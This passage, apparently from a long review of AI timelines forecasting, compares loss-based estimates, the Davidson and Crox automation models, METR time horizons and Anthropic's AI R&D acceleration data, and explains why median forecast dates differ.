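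On the other hand, a finished paper reports the result of an experiment but leaves out most of the thinking, failed attempts and bench time behind it. At about five tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, 21,000 tokens is only 70 minutes of experience. Three months of full-time research at that speed would come to about nine million tokens, and the original formula would then give about 10^52 FLOP. That estimate is absurdly high, since people manage long projects by keeping notes and breaking the work up, and a model can do the same. Still, the job doesn't determine the length of the task in any straightforward way, and the estimate depends largely on the length chosen.

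Barnett and Besiroglu have to guess how long the model's output must remain indistinguishable from human writing, much as Cotra has to guess the horizon length. Their quantity is easier to test, but on present evidence it is about as uncertain.

### Extrapolating by seven orders of magnitude

The scientific paper example extends the Chinchilla curve from 6 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, or about 7.5 orders of magnitude. The compute-optimal model at that scale would have 8 × 10^13 parameters and train on 4 × 10^16 tokens, about 1,100 times as many tokens as Qwen3-4B was trained on. Like Kokotajlo's GPT-7, it would need a lot of data other than text, and the curve might not hold for other kinds of data.

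Small errors in the exponents also grow when the curve is extrapolated this far. Epoch AI treats α and β as uncertain by about 0.05 each. Raising both by that amount gives an estimate of 10^27 FLOP for the paper, and lowering both gives 10^37. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because A and B would also have to change for the curve to keep fitting the models already trained.

Researchers would also have trouble telling when a model had reached the required loss. The two fits differ by 0.13 in their estimates of E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, while the worked example requires a model to come within 0.0167 of E. That difference is about eight times the gap researchers would need to measure.

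The curve also describes one training recipe applied to one kind of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Their runs were tiny by current standards, so the relative gains may differ at the frontier. Still, if developers improve models largely by choosing better text, loss on the average web page becomes a worse guide to what they are building.

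### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 onwards

Until recently, outsiders could test very little of this on frontier models, because the leading companies kept their prediction losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict better, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

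OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own source code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the post. Current models score below 0.8. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

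Pachocki links these scores to abilities. At GPT-4's level, models could reason usefully in writing, which made the later reasoning models possible. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

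Barnett and Besiroglu try to calculate what loss a task requires, whereas Pachocki has watched abilities appear as loss fell and expects more to appear as it falls further. Past drops in loss give some reason to expect a new ability from the next drop, but much less reason to expect it at a loss of 0.69 in particular. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. "Transformative" here need not mean a change as large as the industrial revolution.

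These figures also depend on the floor, as Pachocki acknowledges. Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go on this code, and near the floor a small improvement could be a large advance. If the floor is 0.6, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the excess loss from 0.31 to 0.16, so a judge would need almost twice as many tokens to detect the model. At 0.69, the judge would need 3.4 times as many as for GPT-4. If the floor is 0.3, these multiples fall to about 1.3 at 0.76 and 1.6 at 0.69.

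Even with the floor, the published chart would not give a training compute requirement, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead, which would show whether loss has followed a scaling law or whether better data and algorithms have shifted the curve.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The chart's most surprising feature is a bend in early 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed it with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

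thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

Many people attribute the recent acceleration to AI itself, since coding agents now do much of the work at AI companies. If they are right, the fall should continue at this faster rate or speed up further, and forecasts that assume steady algorithmic progress will predict dates that are too late.

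gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a duller explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of research reached a model at once, and the company could also use computing capacity that it hadn't yet put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it. It has the advantage of explaining the flat stretch and the bend together. It also implies that the fall will slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

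The bend could also come partly from how the loss was measured, as the philosopher Toby Ord worries. OpenAI admits that the set of held-out code is small, though thezvi doubts that this is the cause. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer starting with GPT-4o, which was two years too early to cause the bend but could affect the earlier results. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each is harder to guess, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its progress from 2023 to 2024 was better than it looks. A more likely cause of the bend is a larger share of code in the training data, because it would lower the loss on this particular test more than on other text.

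Other measures of ability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, so two models could predict the next token equally well but gain very different amounts from a long chain of reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

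gw's explanation seems the most likely for OpenAI, because it accounts for the most with the least. Losses from other companies are the best way to test it, since a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't affect them. Anthropic published its own curve in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, notes a sharp drop for an internal model from November, the last of three that Anthropic hasn't released. That slightly favours a cause shared by the whole industry, but one model is not a trend.

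### Ability without lower loss

Anthropic's curve came with a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. According to oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's models differ even more.

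| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Score on AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on this index. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, so learning to reason raised the score about twice as much as GPT-4.5's improvement in prediction did.

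The timing of improvements in loss and capability doesn't match either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, traces that change to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in pace only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause, a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that came later at Anthropic. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to improve faster, but the capability indices showed no matching acceleration.

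Loss is of some use as a guide. Anthropic's November model improved sharply on both measures, scoring well above Fable 5.2 for capability, and a better predictor gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. But comparisons are safest between models from the same company that had similar training after pretraining. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared across companies. Kaplan warns that a company could also shift the number by changing its training or the format of the test. KIberblick adds that Google DeepMind researchers showed in January 2026 that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean a better model.

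None of this refutes the Direct Approach, which assumes only that a sufficiently low loss is enough for competence, not that it is necessary. But models can also become competent in other ways, which are now responsible for a large part of progress, and Barnett and Besiroglu's formula includes none of them. If a model learns to reason while its loss stays the same, it gets closer to being transformative, but the formula doesn't count that progress. An estimate based on loss is therefore likely to be too high, by an amount that can't be determined from the loss curve.

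## Estimates worked back from what present systems can do

Loss leaves out much of what models learn after pretraining, so some forecasters start instead from the work AI can already do. They estimate what share of human tasks present systems could take over, then how much more effective compute it would take to cover the rest:

training requirement = present effective compute × 10^(OOMs still to go)

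The best-known version is the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) by Tom Davidson, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy. It examines how quickly AI would go from doing a modest part of human work to doing all of it.

### Davidson's gap

Davidson took his requirement for full automation, 10^36 FLOP, from the biological anchors, then estimated how much less compute partial automation would need. In his central case, going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate 20% takes two more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. AI would therefore be able to automate 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 1% at 10^30.

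Each cognitive task counts toward these percentages in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020, so a task that accounted for 2% of that pay counts as 2%. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the AI and the surrounding workflow would be profitable and take less than a year. The task is automated only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If AI could do half of all cognitive work but there was only enough hardware to run one copy, it would automate almost none of that work.

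Davidson weighed seven considerations to set the size of the gap, including how AI performance changes with model size in different domains and how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Comparisons between animals suggest a narrow gap. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, and by Cotra's formula a network three times larger takes only about seven times as much compute to train. So less than one OOM separates an animal that can do almost no human jobs from one that can do all of them. Comparisons between tasks suggest a wider gap, since computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before they could write a decent essay. Davidson's figure of six OOMs is a judgement about how to weigh such evidence, none of which measures automation directly.

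### Crox's lower requirement

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model to fit the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crox estimated their training compute at about 10^27 effective FLOP, counting algorithmic gains since 2022. One input was Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, and a tenfold gain in algorithms over two years raises that to about 4 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Crox's overall figure is higher, presumably because of the estimates for o1 and Claude.

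Davidson's original numbers imply that systems of this size would automate only about 0.01% of tasks. Crox thought they could already automate 1 to 10% of AI research tasks, and used 2.5% as a central estimate. Crox kept Davidson's gap and worked out a new requirement. The calculation below assumes that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the automated share by a constant factor within each part of the gap.

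- Distance from 1% to 2.5%: 2 × log(2.5) / log(20) = 0.6 OOMs
- Distance from 2.5% to 20%: 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 OOMs
- Distance from 20% to 100%: 4 OOMs
- Still to go: 5.4 OOMs
- Requirement: 10^27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP

Crox gives about 2 × 10^32, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. Both inputs are open to doubt, and the next table varies them. Crox used the narrower gap, 4.5 orders of magnitude, in an aggressive scenario. The table also includes a wider gap of 9 orders of magnitude for comparison. In each case, a third of the gap lies below 20%.

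| Share automated in late 2024 | Gap of 4.5 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 9 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10^31 | 10^33 | 10^36 |
| 2.5% | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^35 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^33 |

With Davidson's gap, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by a factor of about 30. Doubling the gap from 4.5 to 9 OOMs raises the requirement by a factor of 2,000 to 30,000. The gap therefore matters more than the share, although people tend to argue about the share because they have opinions on what AI can do.

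Crox's single observation can't determine both the requirement and the gap. If late-2024 systems automated far more than Davidson's model implied, either the requirement is lower than 10^36 or the gap is wider than six OOMs. Crox lowered the requirement. Someone who trusted the anchors could have kept 10^36 and widened the gap to about ten OOMs, which fits the 2.5% equally well. A second observation at a different level of effective compute would help distinguish between these explanations, if forecasters measured the share the same way both times.

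The 2.5% was close to a guess, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data. METR had found in July 2024 that the best models did about as well on its tasks as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. On a later set of research engineering problems, models matched people who had about four hours, though people gained much more from extra time. The models were clearly useful, but there is no agreed way to convert these results into a percentage of all the work in a laboratory.

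Crox also used the share of AI research tasks that AI can do to estimate the compute needed to automate the whole economy. AI will probably automate AI research sooner than most work, because the research involves a lot of programming and produces many results that a computer can check. If 2.5% of AI research corresponded to 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks, the requirement would be 10^33, four times higher. This correction is small compared with the usual uncertainty in such estimates, but it could become much larger as AI improves faster at software than at other work.

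### Tying compute to time horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, starts from METR's measurements instead of a guessed share. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The group's model, published in December 2025, relates this horizon to effective compute and estimates how much more compute would lengthen the horizon enough for AI to do all of an AI company's coding. It then models research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. As AI takes over more of the research, algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute again. The group revised its inputs during 2026 as newer measurements came out.

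The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that horizons used to double about every seven months and more recently have doubled about every four. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At the recent pace of three doublings a year, each doubling of the horizon takes 0.39 OOMs. If the present horizon is 12 hours and automating all coding requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon would need to double 7.4 times, which takes 2.9 OOMs of effective compute.

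Requiring a horizon of ten working years instead of one would take another 1.3 OOMs, and no experiment has shown which is right. METR's tasks are also tidier than real projects, so an AI may need a very long horizon on them before it can replace a team of programmers. The AI Futures Project has to choose the required horizon by judgement, much as Davidson had to choose the gap.

The estimate also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as many OOMs of compute as the last. If each takes 10% fewer, the example needs only 2.1 OOMs to reach a working year, and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.9.

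That assumption was a problem in the group's earlier forecast, published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less calendar time than the one before. The blogger titotal, a physicist, pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, AI reaches a horizon of one working month in about 25 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes just under 40 months, only about 15 months longer. titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly when run backwards.

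Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, agreed with some of the criticisms, and the group corrected several errors. But he defended the general shape of the growth curve. He argued that a system that can do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also take fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

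The reply is a good argument that the curve must bend eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right rate. Those two assumptions largely determined the forecast. The December model improves on its predecessor by relating horizons to effective compute rather than to calendar time, so a slowdown in spending also slows the growth of horizons. It still depends on an assumption about how quickly the doublings get easier.

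### What the horizons measure

Present horizons are hard to measure because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the example above, that interval leaves between 1.9 and 3.4 OOMs to go before a working year. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought that much too low.

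The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about half an order of magnitude of effective compute in the example. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they would for a typical worker.

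Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. METR's original method treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who fits one straight line to the whole range will underestimate the compute needed for each further doubling of the time horizon, because some past doublings took almost no extra compute.

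The recent trend may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised tasks from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to developers shifting compute into reinforcement learning, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of their spending.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks whose results can be checked, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models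 to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The AI Futures Project is right to treat research taste as a separate stage, because a time horizon on coding tasks, however long, would be weak evidence of it.

There is some evidence of progress on taste. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that looked at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project.

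### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is the closest published figure yet to the share that Davidson's model requires as an input.

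IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company got this number. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through AI assisting, collaborating and leading, to AI working entirely on its own. To "lead" a task, AI must do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

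Crox's central scenario was that AI would automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. The 26% figure seems to meet that prediction only if leading a task counts as automating it.

Davidson counts a task as automated when AI can replace the people who do it. A supervisor who writes the instruction, checks the result and sometimes starts again is still doing part of the task, often the part that is hardest to replace. According to The Next Web, human review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. If people still spend a fifth of their former time on the work Claude leads, they save about 21% of their total time, and research speeds up by a factor of 1 / 0.79, or less than 1.3.

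The two measures also weight tasks differently. Davidson values each task at its 2020 pay, while Anthropic samples whatever its staff are doing now. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected to any measure of the fraction of work AI does, because AI changes what work a company does. For example, when AI makes small experiments easier to run, people run many that they wouldn't have bothered with before. The share of work that AI leads could therefore rise a long way through extra low-value work while people still do the difficult work.

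The sudden rise from 1% to 26% is another reason for caution. By Davidson's gap, it should take 2.65 OOMs of effective compute. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by only 0.6 OOMs in six months, or 1.2 if progress has doubled in speed. Taken literally, this would mean that Davidson's gap is several times too wide and that full automation is less than two OOMs away, but the rating scale is a more likely explanation. If much of the work was already near the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in Claude would move a lot of it across at once. Claude also did the rating, so the later ratings may be generous.

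### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

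The published case that Anthropic is improving its models faster depends mainly on AECI, the company's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

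Much of this cannot be checked from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

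The graph may also show a jump rather than a steady acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than earlier models, and a larger model can raise scores once without making later progress faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a one-time jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. So the critics mostly dispute the size of the acceleration. Nearly every reading of the data shows some acceleration, but a forecaster would have good grounds for using 1.5 instead of 2.

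Anthropic's own figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low.

### From a speed-up back to a share

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because AI research speeds up only the algorithmic part of effective compute. If algorithms and training compute had each supplied half of the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

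Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that the gain takes about ten times as much labour, as if everyone at the company had ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported that their own work was sped up about twelvefold, though METR (2026) warned in May that staff surveys of this kind provide little evidence.

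Estimates of how much researchers must speed up to double progress vary with the assumptions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. Anthropic had suggested that it would take ten times the speed-up it then observed, or around fortyfold.

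AI could speed up research tenfold without fully automating any task, by making people ten times as fast at tasks they still direct. If AI instead did a share *a* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. More than 90% of Anthropic's work involves at least collaboration with Claude, so much of the speed-up probably comes from people working faster with AI. METR's May review made the related point that AI research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automates it.

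The choice between these readings greatly changes the training requirement. A 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP equals between 8 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^29 effective FLOP on Crox's 2022 scale, depending on whether algorithms improved threefold or sixfold a year. The figures below use 3 × 10^28, a round number in the middle of that range, and keep Davidson's gap.

| Reading of the 2026 evidence | Share automated | OOMs still to go | Requirement |
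|---|---|---|---|
| Claude does almost nothing entirely alone | 1% | 6 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Work that Claude leads counts as automated | 26% | 3.35 | 7 × 10^31 |
| Automated tasks explain all of a tenfold speed-up | 90% | 0.26 | 5 × 10^28 |

The last reading is hard to believe, even for AI research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could develop a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after the agents had used thousands of dollars of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

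The 1% reading is probably too strict. Davidson's definition allows a year for adapting AI to a task, and some of the work that Claude now leads would need no supervisor by the end of that year. But these are all shares of AI research at Anthropic, which builds AI, has ample computing power and employs people who are unusually good at using it. The share of cognitive work across the whole economy must be a good deal lower. If the gap really is six OOMs, a figure of a few per cent would put the requirement at around 10^33 to 10^34 FLOP, somewhat above Crox's estimate but well below Davidson's 10^36.

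The acceleration brings the forecast date closer whether AI achieved it by replacing researchers or by helping them, even if it is not evidence about the compute requirement. A forecaster who also lowers the requirement because of the acceleration needs independent evidence about the share. The best available so far is a company's rating of its own work, made by its own model.

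## Why the methods give different median dates

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasts in the table below have median dates from 2027 to the early 2050s, and differences in the assumed growth rate account for more of that range than differences in the requirement do.

Cotra's 2020 report has the latest of these dates. It gives TAI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The earliest dates are from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without any AI.

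| Forecast | Target | Requirement in FLOP (year of algorithms) | Growth in effective compute | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative model becomes affordable | 10^35 (2020) | About 2.5-fold a year on average | About 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The same | 80% chance that 10^35 is enough (2020) | As in Cotra | About 2040 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI | Personal judgement, no single figure | Personal judgement | About 2040 |
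| Direct Approach, 2023 | TAI | About 10^32 (2023) | Spending up 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, plus better chips and algorithms | 2029 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Full automation | 10^36 (2022) | About 2.5-fold a year, then faster as AI does research | 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | Full automation | 2 × 10^32 (2022) | About 12-fold a year, slowing after 2025 | Late 2028 (central case) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No single figure | Progress already 1.7 times as fast because of AI | 2027 |

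These dates are for different events. Cotra's 2020 date is the year a developer could first afford the training run, while Davidson and Crox forecast the automation of the whole economy. AI research will probably be automated before most other work, so the AI Futures Project would have an earlier date than Crox even if they agreed about everything else. Crox's date is also a central case rather than a median, and the mean of Crox's scenarios is 2030.

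### Moving probability below 10^35

Kokotajlo's calculation in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* changes only one of Cotra's inputs. Cotra gives a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms. If a forecaster raises this to 80% but keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution below that point, every cumulative probability in that range rises by a factor of 1.6. Cotra's 30% mark then becomes the 48% mark, which is nearly the new median. Her chart of dates reaches 30% a little after 2040 and 50% a little after 2050, so the forecaster's median is about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

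Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate of how much the disagreement matters, since his own answer was 90%. He recalls getting a median of around 2030 when he also changed Cotra's other inputs to values he believed. Carlsmith's answers imply a median requirement of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. When Kokotajlo entered that figure in Davidson's model, the model gave a 50% chance by 2033.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reader noticed that the implied probability per year drops sharply after the median, from almost 4 percentage points in the late 2030s to 1 point in the 2040s. Cotra has since given a milestone weaker than TAI a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The probabilities in her 2020 model were about 5% and 10% by those dates.

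### Requirement against growth

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and 10^35 FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher. According to Crox, Davidson's model assumed that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 OOMs, while Epoch AI later measured 12-fold annual growth, or 1.08 OOMs.

| Requirement (2020 algorithms) | 2.5-fold growth a year | 12-fold growth a year |
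|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP | 2049 | 2031 |
| 10^32 FLOP | 2041 | 2028 |

In this comparison, the growth rate affects the median date more than the compute requirement does. Faster growth brings the date forward by 18 years for the higher requirement and by more than 13 for the lower one. Cutting the requirement a thousandfold brings it forward by less than eight years at the slow rate and less than three at the fast one. To move the date from 2049 to 2031 by changing only the requirement, a forecaster would have to lower it to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is below Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor.

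The effect of the compute requirement on the median date also depends on the growth rate. Each additional order of magnitude delays the date by two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but by less than one year at 12-fold. At the faster rate, the thousandfold disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra in 2021 would now amount to about three years.

Epoch AI's version of the Direct Approach has a median of 2029, but its 90% date is 2084. The probability of TAI reaches 57% by 2030 and only 91% by 2100, mostly because the model limits how far spending can grow. Spending on a training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and roughly triples each year until it reaches a maximum share of world output. The median for that maximum is about 0.14%, or some $165 billion, which spending would reach in about 2030. If TAI needs more compute than developers can buy by then, the wait could be very long.

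The median also depends on which spending trend is used. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, because it switched from the trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. The midpoint rose from about 1.6-fold to about threefold a year, which adds more than a quarter of an OOM to projected spending every year. The older trend might still have been reasonable for a forecast about enormous training runs. Crox, using later data, puts spending growth at about 2.5-fold a year, near the bottom of the newer range.

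Crox finds that updating only the growth rates in Davidson's model moves full automation from around 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the compute requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32, moves it to 2032, and making both changes moves it to late 2028. The lower requirement has a slightly bigger effect than the updated growth rates partly because it is a reduction of nearly four orders of magnitude. In Davidson's model, AI also speeds up progress once it can do a fair share of research, so the initial growth rate matters for only part of the time before full automation. A lower requirement makes that speed-up start earlier, because the model places partial automation a fixed number of orders of magnitude below full automation.

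### What the early forecasts got wrong

In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her underestimating algorithmic progress. She and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%, or threefold. He thinks they forecast spending and the price of computation well. By his account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

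Crox has 2.5-fold and 12-fold for the same two quantities. The lower figure follows from the original settings of Davidson's interactive model:

- Share of world output spent on semiconductors of all kinds: up 19% a year
- Share of that computing power used to train AI: up 55% a year
- World output: up 3% a year
- Physical compute: 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 = 1.9-fold a year
- Inputs to software research: up 18% a year, with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of inputs
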